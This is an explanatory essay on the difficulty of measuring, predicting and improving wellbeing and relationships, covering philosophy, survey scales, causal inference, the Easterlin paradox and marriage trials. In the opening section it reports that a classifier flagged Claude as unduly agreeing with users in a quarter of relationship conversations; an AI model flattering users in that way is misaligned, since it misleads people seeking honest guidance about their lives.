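# Why AI struggles to predict and improve human wellbeing and relationships, and why both are hard to quantify

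## What wellbeing and relationship quality are, and what predicting or improving them means

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about what it consists in. Psychologists, economists and government statisticians have mostly studied it through surveys that ask people to rate their lives and feelings on numbered scales. They treat the answers as a measure of subjective wellbeing, meaning how people judge their own lives and how they feel, as opposed to outside indicators such as income or health. To study relationships, researchers score how content partners are and record whether they stay together. Researchers now train artificial intelligence (AI) models to predict these scores, and many people ask AI chatbots how they should live. How well either can work depends on the software and on the older problem of how to define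 wellbeing and measure it.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she and her boyfriend have quarrelled for months, and asks whether she should leave him. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from March and April 2026, and found some 38,000 in which people wanted to know what to do in their own lives. Of those, 12 per cent were about relationships. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says that when a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should ask questions and help the user weigh the pros and cons rather than give an answer.

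The chatbot has good reasons to hold back. To answer outright, it would need to predict how she will feel if she stays, estimate how much leaving would change that, and have a standard for deciding which future is better. It has only her side of the story to predict from, and it may accept that side too readily. Anthropic's automatic classifier flagged undue agreement with the user in 25 per cent of Claude's relationship conversations, against 9 per cent of guidance conversations overall. Estimating the effect of leaving is even harder, because nobody ever observes both futures, and data can't determine the standard for choosing between them.

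### Three accounts of a good life

The usual classification of such standards goes back to *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), an appendix to Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons*. Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is the one that best fulfills the person's desires. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them, and that others, such as being deceived, are bad for people whether or not they want to avoid them.

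Suppose the woman could have one of two lives. In the first, she marries her boyfriend, the quarrels stop, and she is content for forty years, never learning that he was unfaithful for most of them. In the second, she leaves and later settles with a man who is honest with her, and those years are pleasant but somewhat less so. A hedonist ranks the first life higher, because an affair she never discovers takes nothing away from her experience. A desire theorist's ranking depends on what she wants. If she strongly wants not to be deceived, the first life is worse, even though she dies believing that her wish came true. If she would prefer a comfortable marriage to an honest one even after learning all the facts, the desire theorist agrees with the hedonist. A list theorist who gives deception enough weight against the lost pleasure still prefers the second life. More data would not settle the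 disagreement, because all three theorists already know every fact about both lives.

Each view has a well-known difficulty. Against hedonism, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked for the rest of your life without your knowing that you were plugged in. Most people recoil at the idea, apparently because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had. Roger Crisp explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* that hedonists can reply that people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it, so the pleasure that comes from valuing real achievement may justify the habit of valuing it. Crisp thinks philosophers who reject hedonism after only briefly considering the machine do so too quickly.

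Parfit challenged the desire theory that wellbeing is the sum of satisfied desires by imagining an injection that gives you a fierce craving every morning. You also get a free supply of a drug that ends the craving but gives no pleasure. On this theory, the injection improves your life, which is hard to believe. Parfit's solution is to count only global desires, those about one's life as a whole or a large part of it, and nearly everyone has a global desire not to be an addict. This does not settle the case of a monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood and chooses to stay because he cannot picture any other life. Someone who has only ever lived with one partner may be in a similar position.

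The usual objection to objective lists is that they are elitist, because they count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. The objection is stronger if a company writes the list for everyone who uses its chatbot. One answer is to put autonomy, or living by one's own judgment, on the list. A chatbot that helps the woman think without giving her a verdict is at least consistent with valuing autonomy.

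The disagreement may matter less in practice than the examples suggest. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) points out that a person who is happy, successful, wise and loved does well on every plausible theory. But the disagreement can still matter in decisions such as break-ups, where people often have to give up one of these goods to get another.

### What researchers record

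Economists long favoured desires over pleasures because pleasure is private and hard to compare between people, whereas economists can observe choices, rank them and put a price on them. Surveys have since returned attention to people's inner states. By 2023, close to 90 per cent of the OECD's member countries, which are mostly rich, were collecting life satisfaction data in national household surveys, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025).

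The OECD divides subjective wellbeing into life evaluation, affect and a sense of purpose, which it calls *eudaimonia*. Its *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) gives the exact questions. For life satisfaction, a person's overall rating of their life, the interviewer asks "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" and the respondent picks a number from 0 (not at all satisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied). For purpose, respondents rate how worthwhile they feel the things they do in life are. For affect, a person's pleasant and unpleasant feelings from moment to moment, they rate how much of yesterday they spent feeling happy, worried, calm or sad. The OECD advises against the affect questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people because any one person's yesterday may have been unusual. Unusual days average out across thousands of respondents, but a chatbot advising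 one person can't average across people.

All these answers rank people, but researchers disagree about whether the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 7 to 8.

The two main quantities for relationships are satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of how good their relationship is, and stability, whether the couple stays together. The OECD cites evidence that dissatisfaction with a marriage predicts divorce, but a dissatisfied couple may stay together because of their children or mortgage. A researcher who measures only stability would count that couple as a success.

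The measures roughly match the theories. The Happier Lives Institute pairs affect with hedonism, and life satisfaction with the fulfilment of global desires. What is good for people by one measure is usually good by the other, but a high income raises life satisfaction more than affect, so a better-paid job in a distant city can look better on life satisfaction than on affect. No survey question of this kind corresponds to the objective list. The deceived wife would rate her life, her feelings yesterday and her marriage highly.

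### Predicting a score

Once wellbeing or relationship quality has been scored as a number, a computer can try to predict it. In machine learning, software works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Given ten thousand people's questionnaires and life satisfaction scores, it searches for the combination of answers that best reproduces the scores. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a machine-learning system that learns from an enormous quantity of text which words are likely to come next. Companies then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its replies, so that it can hold a conversation. This kind of training doesn't require any record of how people fared after asking for advice.

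Correlation measures how closely two numbers move together, from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. For *Heads or Tails* (2020), the economist Steven Levitt set up a website where people stuck on a decision could toss a virtual coin, then surveyed them two and six months later. At two months, people's happiness had a correlation of 0.67 with their guess at how happy their friends would say they were. Its correlation with whether they thought they had decided correctly was 0.18, so happy people were only slightly more likely than unhappy ones to think they had made the right choice.

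R², or variance explained, is the share of the differences between people that a model accounts for. If four people have satisfaction scores of 4, 6, 6 and 8, guessing the average of 6 for everyone gives squared errors that add up to 8. A model that predicts 5, 5, 7 and 7 is off by one point each time, so its squared errors add up to 4. Its R² is 0.5 because it halves the squared error. With a single predictor and the best-fitting straight line, R² is the square of the correlation. In Levitt's data, the correlation between happiness at two months and at six months was 0.47, so people's earlier ratings accounted for about 22 per cent of the differences in happiness between them four months later.

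These figures mean little unless the researcher tests the model out of sample, on people whose data played no part in building it. If a standard regression predicts 60 people's happiness from their answers to 50 questions unrelated to happiness, it will still reach an R² of about 0.85 on those 60 people, because with so many questions it can fit chance patterns in their data. On 60 new people, its R² will usually fall below zero, meaning it predicts worse than guessing the average.

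Predictions may also fail because of the score itself. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random noise. Suppose a thousand people rate their lives twice, two weeks apart, and the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.7. If their lives have not changed in the meantime, about 30 per cent of the variation is noise, and no model could predict it (researchers call the resulting limit on R² the noise ceiling). Validity is whether the score reflects what it is meant to measure. A phone could count the messages between two partners with a reliability of 0.95, but if the count had a correlation of only 0.1 with how satisfied they are, it would not be a valid measure of their satisfaction.

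### Estimating what a change would do

Some decisions need only a good forecast. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with two decisions about rain. A person who sees clouds and wonders whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. A policymaker who faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The paper argues that economists have neglected the many decisions of the first kind. A couple deciding whether to sign a five-year lease together mostly needs a forecast of whether the relationship will last, although the lease itself may help keep them together. A woman deciding whether to leave her partner needs to know what effect leaving would have.

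She cannot learn this by comparing people who left their partners with people who stayed, because the two groups already differed. In Levitt's study, people who made a change were younger, poorer, less educated and less likely to be married than those who did not, and they surely differed in ways that no survey recorded. Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who gets a treatment. If 300 of 1,000 volunteers are depressed and coin flips split the volunteers into two groups, each group will contain about 150 of the depressed volunteers. Every other trait, measured or not, will also be split about evenly. A later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must then come from the treatment.

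No researcher can order couples to separate. Levitt's way round this was to randomise a recommendation. His site recorded 1,686 tosses on "Should I break up", in which heads, say, meant leave and tails meant stay, and people were free to ignore the result. Six months later, on a scale that Levitt's 2016 working paper of the same title gives as 1 to 10, those who had left were 0.28 points happier than those who had stayed, a gap small enough to be chance. But this is the comparison between different sorts of people again. The coin allows a better one:

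effect of leaving = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) ÷ (share who left after heads − share who left after tails)

People who got heads were about 16 percentage points more likely to have left, and Levitt's estimates imply that they were about 0.42 points happier on average. The coin changed the behaviour of only 16 people in every hundred, so those 16 must account for the whole difference. Dividing 0.42 by 0.157 gives an effect of 2.7 points each.

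That estimate is almost ten times the plain gap, but its standard error is 1.26, so the data are compatible with anything from about 0.2 to 5.2 points. The estimate at two months was much smaller and could not be distinguished from zero. The division is valid only if the coin affects happiness through the decision alone, and someone who defies a coin might brood about it. The participants were mostly young, male, well-educated followers of Levitt's popular work, and the result applies only to those undecided enough for a coin to sway them. It also leaves out the happiness of the partners they left. The direction may well be right for people on the edge of leaving, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The study does show that the gap between leavers and stayers can be a poor guide to the effect of leaving, however accurately a model predicts that gap.

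Researchers compare results across different scales by converting them into effect sizes. An effect size is the difference a treatment makes, in standard deviations, and a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores typically spread around the average. If coaching raises satisfaction from 7.0 to 7.4 and the standard deviation is 2 points, the effect size is 0.2. Levitt puts half a point on his happiness scale at nearly one-fifth of a standard deviation, so 2.7 points would be roughly one standard deviation, a very large effect for a single decision.

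### Steering towards a goal

Optimisation is a further task, in which a system repeatedly chooses actions to increase some quantity. The system needs to know what its actions cause, and somebody has to choose the quantity. Levitt's results show how much that choice can matter. Across all the decisions on his site, making a change had no detectable effect on happiness after two months (0.04 points, with a standard error of 0.14), but it raised people's answers by about a third on a scale from 0 to 1 for having decided correctly. An adviser trying to increase happiness would have found nothing to recommend, while one trying to increase satisfaction with the decision would have urged nearly everyone to change something.

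Companies usually guide their decisions by a proxy, something easier to record than wellbeing or relationship quality. OpenAI says that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users got what they came for, and that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits may be a sign of usefulness, but the woman with the boyfriend might also return every week because the quarrels have not stopped.

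The University of Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre lists measurement, cause and effect, and the coding of algorithms to optimise wellbeing separately in its research programme (*Annual Report 26*, 2026), which seems right. Even a model built only to predict becomes a kind of intervention once people act on its output, since a couple told that they will probably separate may behave differently. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) therefore argues that introducing such a system is a policy change, and that evaluators should compare it with how people would have made the decisions without it. For a chatbot that gives relationship advice, the alternative might be a friend, a counsellor or nobody. In Anthropic's sample, 22 per cent of people mentioned that they had looked for support elsewhere. The company acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether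 Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would otherwise have asked, and it proposes interviewing people after they receive Claude's advice to find out.

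## Earlier attempts to calculate happiness and to predict and improve marriages

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham published a procedure for calculating happiness in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He meant it for lawmakers, who he thought needed to know the size of pleasures and pains because these were the instruments they worked with. For a single person, the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. To judge an act, Bentham added fecundity, the chance that its pleasures will lead to more pleasures; purity, the chance that they will not lead to pains; and extent, the number of people the act affects. The lawmaker adds up the pleasures the act gives one affected person, now and later, and subtracts the pains. He then does the same for everyone else affected and totals the results.

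A woman who often quarrels with her boyfriend could use the same method to decide whether to spend Saturday evening with him. If she expects three hours of pleasure at an intensity of 4, and a one-in-three chance of an hour-long quarrel that would cause pain at an intensity of 9, the evening scores 12 for pleasure and 3 for pain, a net of 9 in its favor. She can judge from experience how long their evenings last and how often they quarrel. But Bentham gave no unit of intensity, so she cannot check the 4 or the 9, or find out whether her boyfriend's 4 is as intense as hers.

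Bentham partly recognized the difficulty of measuring pleasure. He wrote that land is worth more to a buyer the longer he will hold it, the surer he is of getting it and the sooner it will come to him. Buyers don't consider how intense the pleasures it brings will be, he said, because that depends on what each owner does with the land. So buyers already took account of everything in his list of what makes a pleasure valuable that they could count or date, but not intensity. He didn't expect anyone to do the calculation before every decision, only to keep it in mind.

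The economist Francis Edgeworth thought that science would supply the missing unit. Colander (2007), in *Edgeworth's Hedonimeter and the Quest to Measure Utility*, recounts his belief that utility, the economists' word for satisfaction, was directly measurable, and that new work in "physio-psychology" would show how. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth imagined a hedonimeter, an instrument that would trace the height of a person's pleasure from moment to moment, much as a barograph traces air pressure. Happiness over a period is then the area under the curve:

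happiness from time a to time b = ∫ₐᵇ u(t) dt

Here u(t) is the reading at moment t, so one hour at 6 and two hours at 3 give the same total. Edgeworth's unit was the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, and he assumed that all such increases are equal, whoever feels them. On this assumption, a man who can distinguish forty steps between misery and delight has a greater capacity for pleasure than one who can distinguish only twenty, and Edgeworth was willing to conclude that the first man should have more of society's wealth.

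Nobody built Edgeworth's hedonimeter, but psychologists can still use his formula. They can prompt people several times a day to report how they feel and add up the answers, using these reports in place of the instrument's readings.

### Economists stop comparing people

Other economists used comparisons of satisfaction to argue for equality. They reasoned that an extra pound is worth less to people the more money they have, so moving a pound from a rich person to a poor one raises total satisfaction as long as it doesn't reduce production. Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, accepted that a person values each extra unit of a thing less than the last, but denied that this tells us how one person's satisfaction compares with another's.

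Robbins argued that no observation could settle a disagreement about which of two people is more satisfied. If you and I dispute which of two goods A prefers at given prices, we can ask A or watch what A buys. But if we dispute whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking them won't help, because each may insist on being the more satisfied. Testing their blood would, in Robbins's words, be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". If someone claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower caste, we would have no way to refute him, however hateful we found the claim. Nor could anyone show that Edgeworth was right about people's unequal capacities for pleasure.

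Robbins objected to presenting people's equal capacity for satisfaction as a finding. He did not object to assuming it, and thought that societies which assumed otherwise were unstable. The American economist Irving Fisher had tried to measure marginal utility (the value of an extra unit) from statistics, and defended his method by saying "the problems of life cannot and do not wait". Robbins answered that Fisher, too, had reached his result only by making a conventional assumption.

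Robbins shows that observed choices cannot prove that one person is more satisfied than another, but not that the comparison is meaningless. He admitted that people make such comparisons every day. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment first published in 1938, he called the practical implications of his differences with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender". They were larger in academic economics, where many economists came to call a change an improvement only if it made at least one person better off and nobody worse off. That standard cannot rank most break-ups as better or worse than staying together, because they leave one partner better off and the other worse off. Robbins's argument is still a useful warning that a total of different people's satisfactions always contains a moral assumption about how much each person counts.

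### The ladder and the statistics office

In 1959 the American psychologist Hadley Cantril showed people a picture of a ladder, with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst at the bottom, and asked where they currently stood on it. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) assembles a series of comparable American answers from those interviews to 2008. Respondents decide for themselves what the two ends of the ladder mean, which makes the question easy to ask anywhere. But a farmer and a banker who both choose step 7 may have very different ideas of the best and worst possible life.

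Since 1972 the US General Social Survey has asked people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. The World Values Survey asks people to rate their life satisfaction from 1 to 10, and the polling company Gallup has asked people around the world to rate their lives on Cantril's ladder every year since 2005. *The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O'Connor, 2025) reports that by 2019 Gallup had at least 12 years of data for each of 123 countries. These questions are not quite interchangeable, though researchers often treat them as if they were. A second article with the same title (O'Connor, 2026) cites evidence that the ladder may be more sensitive to power and wealth than the life satisfaction question is.

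Governments then began to use the answers. Prati and Senik report that 85 per cent of the OECD countries that have a national wellbeing framework include life satisfaction in it. In 2021 the British Treasury encouraged officials to weigh the costs and benefits of policies by their effect on life satisfaction. Its guidance uses a unit called the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction on the 0–10 scale for one person for one year. It values a WELLBY at about £13,000 in 2019 prices. A counselling service that raised 1,000 people's life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years would produce 400 WELLBYs, worth £5.2 million.

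The Treasury's calculation follows Bentham's, but uses questionnaire answers. The points stand for intensity, the years for duration and the 1,000 people for extent. It also relies on the assumption Robbins identified, because it counts a point as equally valuable whoever gains it and wherever on the scale they start. Some economists doubt that anyone can validly average such answers, let alone put a monetary value on them. The Treasury can only defend its method in the way Robbins allowed, by arguing that officials must choose somehow and that counting everyone's points equally is a reasonable convention.

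### The Easterlin paradox

Economic growth may not be a reliable way for governments to raise average life satisfaction. In 1974 Richard Easterlin, the first economist to study happiness data, found that happiness in the United States had not risen along with income over the long run. Yet at any one time, richer people are happier on average than poorer people in the same country, and richer countries are happier than poorer ones. Easterlin and others later extended the work to countries around the world. In its modern form, the Easterlin paradox is that happiness does not grow faster in countries whose incomes grow faster over the long run.

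Easterlin's main explanation was that people compare themselves with others. Easterlin and O'Connor give the example of a man who is 5 feet 9 inches tall. He is tall in India, where the average man is 5 feet 6, but not in the United States, where the average is 5 feet 10. People judge their incomes in the same way. A woman whose pay doubles while her friends' pay stays the same will probably feel better off, but if everyone's pay doubles, so does the standard she compares herself with. Research showing that big lottery wins make people happier fits this explanation. Advice to earn more could therefore help any one person who follows it but do little good if everyone did.

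Income and happiness move together in the short run. In the recession of 2007–2009, American happiness fell to its lowest level on record, then recovered with the economy. A test of the paradox therefore has to separate long-run trends from booms and slumps. Easterlin and O'Connor fit a straight line to each country's happiness scores to get the average change per year, then check whether happiness rose faster in countries whose economies grew faster over the same years. In 54 countries with an average of 28 years of data, an extra percentage point of economic growth went with happiness rising only 0.001 points a year faster. At that rate, it would take 1,000 years to gain one point. In 96 countries with shorter Gallup series, the figure was 0.002, or 500 years.

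These results depend on the choice of countries and years. Easterlin and O'Connor leave 13 formerly communist countries out of the main test because the surveys there began only after the economies had collapsed, and so recorded the recovery but not the fall. They also require at least 12 years of data. When they lowered the minimum to 10 years, a significant positive relation appeared in the Gallup data. They attribute this to the short-run relation, which is reasonable, though a critic could say that the paradox appears only under rules that its defenders chose.

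In *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), Stevenson and Wolfers challenged Easterlin's claim that long-term economic growth does not make countries happier. Using several datasets spanning decades, they found that richer countries were clearly happier, with no income beyond which the gains stopped, and that happiness rose within countries as their economies grew. They concluded that a person's absolute income matters a good deal and that comparison with others matters less. In *Paradox Lost?* (2017), Easterlin argued that his critics had mixed long-term trends with short-term slumps and recoveries, which makes a flat trend appear to rise.

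The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) compares more than 150 countries and finds that a country with 2.7 times the income of another scores about 0.6 points higher on the ladder, before adjusting for anything else. An extra percentage point of growth, kept up for a century, multiplies income by 2.7. If happiness rose with income over time as it does across countries, the extra growth would raise happiness by 0.6 points in a century, or 0.006 points a year. Easterlin and O'Connor's estimate is 0.001, with a standard error of 0.002, so it is compatible with values from about −0.003 to 0.005. Their data therefore only narrowly rule out 0.006, and the comparison is rough because the two studies use different questions.

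The same calculation makes one of the paradox's best-known figures look less striking. O'Connor writes that even the largest relation he and Easterlin estimated between growth and happiness, for the formerly communist countries in the Gallup data, implies a wait of about 100 years for one extra point of happiness. That is 0.01 points a year, which is more than the gap between rich and poor countries would suggest. One point is a large difference between countries, so both sides' estimates imply that happiness responds slowly to growth.

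Oparina and colleagues find that higher income raises happiness in poor countries, both between countries and over time. In rich countries, they find no significant effect of income after accounting for health, social support and similar conditions, and in middle-income countries the evidence is mixed. But if income makes people happier partly by making them healthier, holding health constant hides some of its effect. The data also cover only 2009 to 2019, a short period by Easterlin's standard. O'Connor disputes the finding for poor countries. He and Easterlin found no significant relation between growth and happiness across 71 less-developed countries, and in their data Nigeria's average life satisfaction fell between 1990 and 2012 while its GDP per person more than quintupled.

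Still, O'Connor points out that national happiness has risen over long periods in most countries. He cites studies in which economic growth was more likely to go with rising happiness where income inequality was stable or falling and social ties did not weaken. Easterlin himself came to attribute the increases to full employment and welfare policies.

Another possibility is that people did become happier but the surveys did not detect it. Suppose a man rated his life 7 in 1990 and rates it 7 again today, but now says that his life in 1990 was a 5. He may be misremembering. He may also be right, if his idea of the best possible life has improved and he now rates more strictly, so that his old 7 is equivalent to a 5 on today's scale. Prati and Senik use gaps of this kind, with an allowance for memory errors, to correct American scores from the 1950s to the early 2000s. The corrected scores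 rise substantially, roughly in step with GDP, which removes the paradox.

Easterlin explained such gaps by arguing that people asked about their past feelings judge their past circumstances instead. Prati and Senik concede that they cannot separate his explanation from theirs using the surveys, since both predict flat scores and gloomy memories, and they suspect that both are partly true. In their data, Ukrainians' average life satisfaction was the same in 2023 as in 2018, although Russia had invaded in between. It is easier to believe that Ukrainians changed how they used the scale than that the war left them as satisfied as before. The corrected series shows a large fall.

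Which account is right matters a great deal for policy. If people adapt to higher incomes, or if comparison with others cancels out the gains, then growth has failed to make people happier. If people now rate their happiness by a stricter standard, then growth has made them happier but the measure hasn't captured it.

### Forecasting marriages in the 1930s

In the 1930s, while Robbins was warning economists not to compare people's satisfactions, American social scientists began to score marriages. Lewis Terman, a Stanford psychologist best known for his intelligence test, published *Psychological Factors in Marital Happiness* with several colleagues in 1938. They had the husbands and wives of 792 Californian couples fill in long questionnaires separately. A happiness score was based on questions such as how often the couple disagreed, whether they had thought of separating, and whether they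 would marry the same person again. Other questions asked about personality, upbringing and sex. Terman's team then created a second score meant to predict happiness, giving the most weight to the answers that best distinguished happy spouses from unhappy ones. Among the background questions, one of the best predictors was how happy the person's parents had been together.

The sociologists Ernest Burgess and Leonard Cottrell used much the same approach for *Predicting Success or Failure in Marriage* (1939). Burgess had earlier built a points system to forecast which prisoners would break parole. The two surveyed 526 Illinois couples who had been married for one to six years. They gave each couple an adjustment score, in which an answer earned more points the more often it came from people who called their marriage very happy. They then assigned points to facts about each partner's life before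 the wedding, such as education, family background and number of friends, based on how well adjusted people with each characteristic were.

Both teams reported correlations of about 0.5 between forecast and outcome, which is respectable even now. Squaring that figure shows that the forecasts accounted for about a quarter of the variation in outcomes between people. If forecasts and outcomes both follow a bell curve, forecasts this accurate would correctly place about two-thirds of couples in the happier or less happy half, while tossing a coin would correctly place half of them.

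But these weren't really forecasts, because the couples were already married when they filled in the questionnaires, and a happy wife may well remember her childhood more fondly than an unhappy one. The researchers had also chosen the questions and weights to fit the couples they studied, so some of the fit was bound to be due to chance. Their samples were mostly middle-class volunteers from one state.

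To do better, Burgess and another sociologist, Paul Wallin, questioned 1,000 engaged couples in the late 1930s and followed up with 666 of them after three to five years of marriage. *Engagement and Marriage* (1953) reported a correlation of only about 0.3 between background scores from before the wedding and marital success. By the same calculation as before, that puts about 60 per cent of couples in the correct half. In a separate study, the psychologist E. Lowell Kelly followed 300 couples from their engagements in the 1930s until 1980. He and James Conley reported in 1987 that 50 of the 278 couples who married had divorced. The strongest personality predictors were emotional instability in either partner and poor impulse control in the husband, as rated by acquaintances before the wedding. Information from before a marriage can therefore help predict how it turns out decades later, but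 much less than the first questionnaire results seemed to suggest.

The adjustment score that Burgess and Cottrell tried to predict gave couples credit for agreeing with each other, and they concluded that wives did most of the adjusting. A wife who gave way on everything would raise her marriage's score, so even an accurate forecast of the score could be a poor guide to whether the marriage was good for her.

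In 1959 Harvey Locke and Karl Wallace condensed the earlier marriage tests into a short questionnaire that researchers used for decades to measure marital satisfaction. Computer dating firms adopted the idea of matching people by questionnaire, while psychologists such as John Gottman came to rely on watching couples argue.

### Teaching couples to stay together

The questionnaires could at most help couples predict how their marriages would turn out. In the 2000s the US government tried to improve marriages by paying for classes that taught low-income couples how to communicate and manage conflict. Children whose parents stay together do better on average, and earlier trials, mostly with better-off couples, had found that such classes helped. The effect of offering them to large numbers of poor couples was still unknown, so the government commissioned two randomised controlled trials.

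The Building Strong Families trial enrolled about 5,100 unmarried couples who were expecting a baby or had just had one. In eight places around the country, researchers randomly chose which couples could join a programme that offered at least 30 hours of group sessions and a coordinator who could refer them to other services. The programme cost about $11,000 per couple. Fifteen months later, 76 per cent of couples in each group were still romantically involved, and the programme had not improved relationship quality on average. After three years, 57 per cent of the programme couples were still together, compared with 60 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

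The averages hid differences between sites. In Oklahoma City the classes seemed to help a little. In Baltimore, 59 per cent of programme couples were still together after 15 months, against 70 per cent of the control group, and 15 per cent of women in the programme reported a severe physical assault by a partner, against 9 per cent in the control group. With eight sites, some will look good or bad by luck. But the Baltimore figures show why staying together is an awkward measure of success. More break-ups would have been a good result if the classes had helped women to leave violent men. The assault figures make that hard to believe in this case, but counting only break-ups would not have shown whether it was true.

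Supporting Healthy Marriage tested a similar year-long programme on about 6,300 low-income married couples, also in eight locations. It got better attendance and slightly better results. After two and a half years, programme couples reported happier marriages and less conflict than the control group, with effect sizes of around 0.1. But they were no more likely to have stayed together, as about four in five couples in each group had. The programme cost roughly $9,000 per couple. Couples who spend months in a marriage class might rate their marriages more generously without behaving any differently, but trained observers who watched videos of the couples a year into the study also rated the programme couples slightly better.

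Low attendance does not explain these results. Levitt's adjustment for people who ignored his coin would here mean dividing the average effect by the share of couples who attended. In Supporting Healthy Marriage, about four in five programme couples went to at least one workshop, so the average effect of 0.1 becomes about 0.12 for those who did. In Building Strong Families, only a little over half attended any group session, but the average effect was zero, so the adjusted effect is also zero.

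Later programmes did somewhat better. Parents and Children Together, a trial of two programmes with about 1,600 low-income couples, found small improvements in several aspects of relationship quality after a year. In 2020 Brian Doss and colleagues published a trial of two online programmes with 742 low-income couples who were already having trouble. Relationship satisfaction rose by around half a standard deviation more than among couples on a waiting list. That difference may be partly because the trial recruited couples who wanted help with a specific problem, and partly because the couples left waiting were disappointed.

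The big federal trials assigned couples to groups at random and asked both groups the same questions, so they measured outcomes reasonably well. On average, the classes had little effect. A programme that works for volunteers in a small study may do almost nothing when a government offers it to thousands, but these results don't show that nothing helps couples.

### Exercises for happiness

Much popular advice about happiness is aimed at individuals rather than couples, and costs almost nothing to follow. Newspapers and apps recommend keeping a gratitude list, meditating, exercising, spending time outdoors or seeing more of other people. Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, told Science News (*Time in nature or exercise is touted for happiness*) that she began to look into the evidence after a journalist asked her how rigorous it was and she realised she didn't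 know.

In 2023 Dunn and her colleague Dunigan Folk published a review of the five happiness strategies that the media recommend most, counting both affect and life satisfaction as happiness. Scimex's *Media tips on being happy lack scientific evidence* reports that only 57 of the 494 studies they found met their standards. Studies had to be preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data, and had to have enough participants to detect a realistic effect. Folk and Dunn found some decent evidence that gratitude exercises and talking to people briefly lift mood. Almost 95 per cent of the studies of exercise, meditation and time in nature gave no statistically robust proof of a benefit.

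Exercise and meditation may still work, because small studies provide little evidence either way. Suppose keeping a gratitude list raises life satisfaction by an effect size of 0.2, and a researcher tests it on two groups of 30 people. The study has only about a 12 per cent chance of producing a statistically significant result. With so few people, the measured effect has to be about 0.5 or more to count as significant. If journals mostly publish significant results, readers will think gratitude lists are at least two and a half times as effective as they are. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the true effect, the researcher would need about 400 people in each group.

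Other scientists thought Folk and Dunn had been too strict. Geoffrey Bird, a neuroscientist at Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that preregistration "doesn't magically make a bad study good", and that researchers can combine small studies to estimate an effect. Combining them does help if the failed studies are included, but without preregistration it is hard to know how many are missing. A group of critics also published objections to the review's search terms and its definition of happiness, and pointed out that Folk and Dunn had not preregistered the review.

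Pooled results since then suggest that the benefits are real but small. In 2025 Choi and colleagues combined 145 papers on gratitude exercises, with about 25,000 participants in 28 countries, and found an average effect size of about 0.2. This may be an overestimate if studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

Large trials avoid that problem, but their results depend on what researchers measure and when. A 2024 study across 37 research sites randomly assigned about 2,200 people to one of four short mindfulness exercises or to listen to a story. Each exercise reduced stress, measured immediately afterwards, more than the story did. In the MYRIAD trial, published in 2022, teachers in half of about 85 British secondary schools taught their pupils a mindfulness course, while the other schools continued their usual lessons on social and emotional skills. Over 8,000 pupils took part.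 A year later, those who had taken the course had no better wellbeing than the rest and were no less at risk of depression.

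## How a feeling becomes a number on a survey scale

Almost every result so far depends on people turning their feelings into answers on a scale. When an interviewer asks a woman how satisfied she is with her life from 0 to 10, she has to think about her life, choose something to compare it with, and pick a number that fits. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) uses German, British and Australian surveys in which only about 2 per cent of people left such questions unanswered. This suggests that people find the questions easy to answer, but their answers can still be misleading.

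She can't review thirty years in a few seconds, so she relies on whatever comes to mind, and her mood may influence what that is. In a 1983 study by Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, interviewers telephoned students on sunny and rainy days. Students reported more satisfying lives on sunny days. The difference disappeared when the interviewer first asked about the weather, apparently because the students then discounted their mood. The study had fewer than 100 participants, and larger ones have mostly failed to find effects of that size. In 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found no consistent link between weather and life satisfaction among more than a million Americans. In 2017 a team led by Stevie Yap found small effects at most in nine experiments on mood.

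Earlier questions in the survey can also bring things to mind. In 1991 Schwarz and two colleagues reported that people's satisfaction with their marriage and with their life correlated at 0.32 when the life question came first and at 0.67 when the marriage question did. This worried researchers because the General Social Survey asked about marriage just before general happiness in every year but 1972, as Bond and Lang (2018) note in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*. But a large replication project repeated the 1991 experiment with over 7,000 people and found a slightly weaker correlation when the marriage question came first. Perhaps married people think about their marriage anyway when asked about their life.

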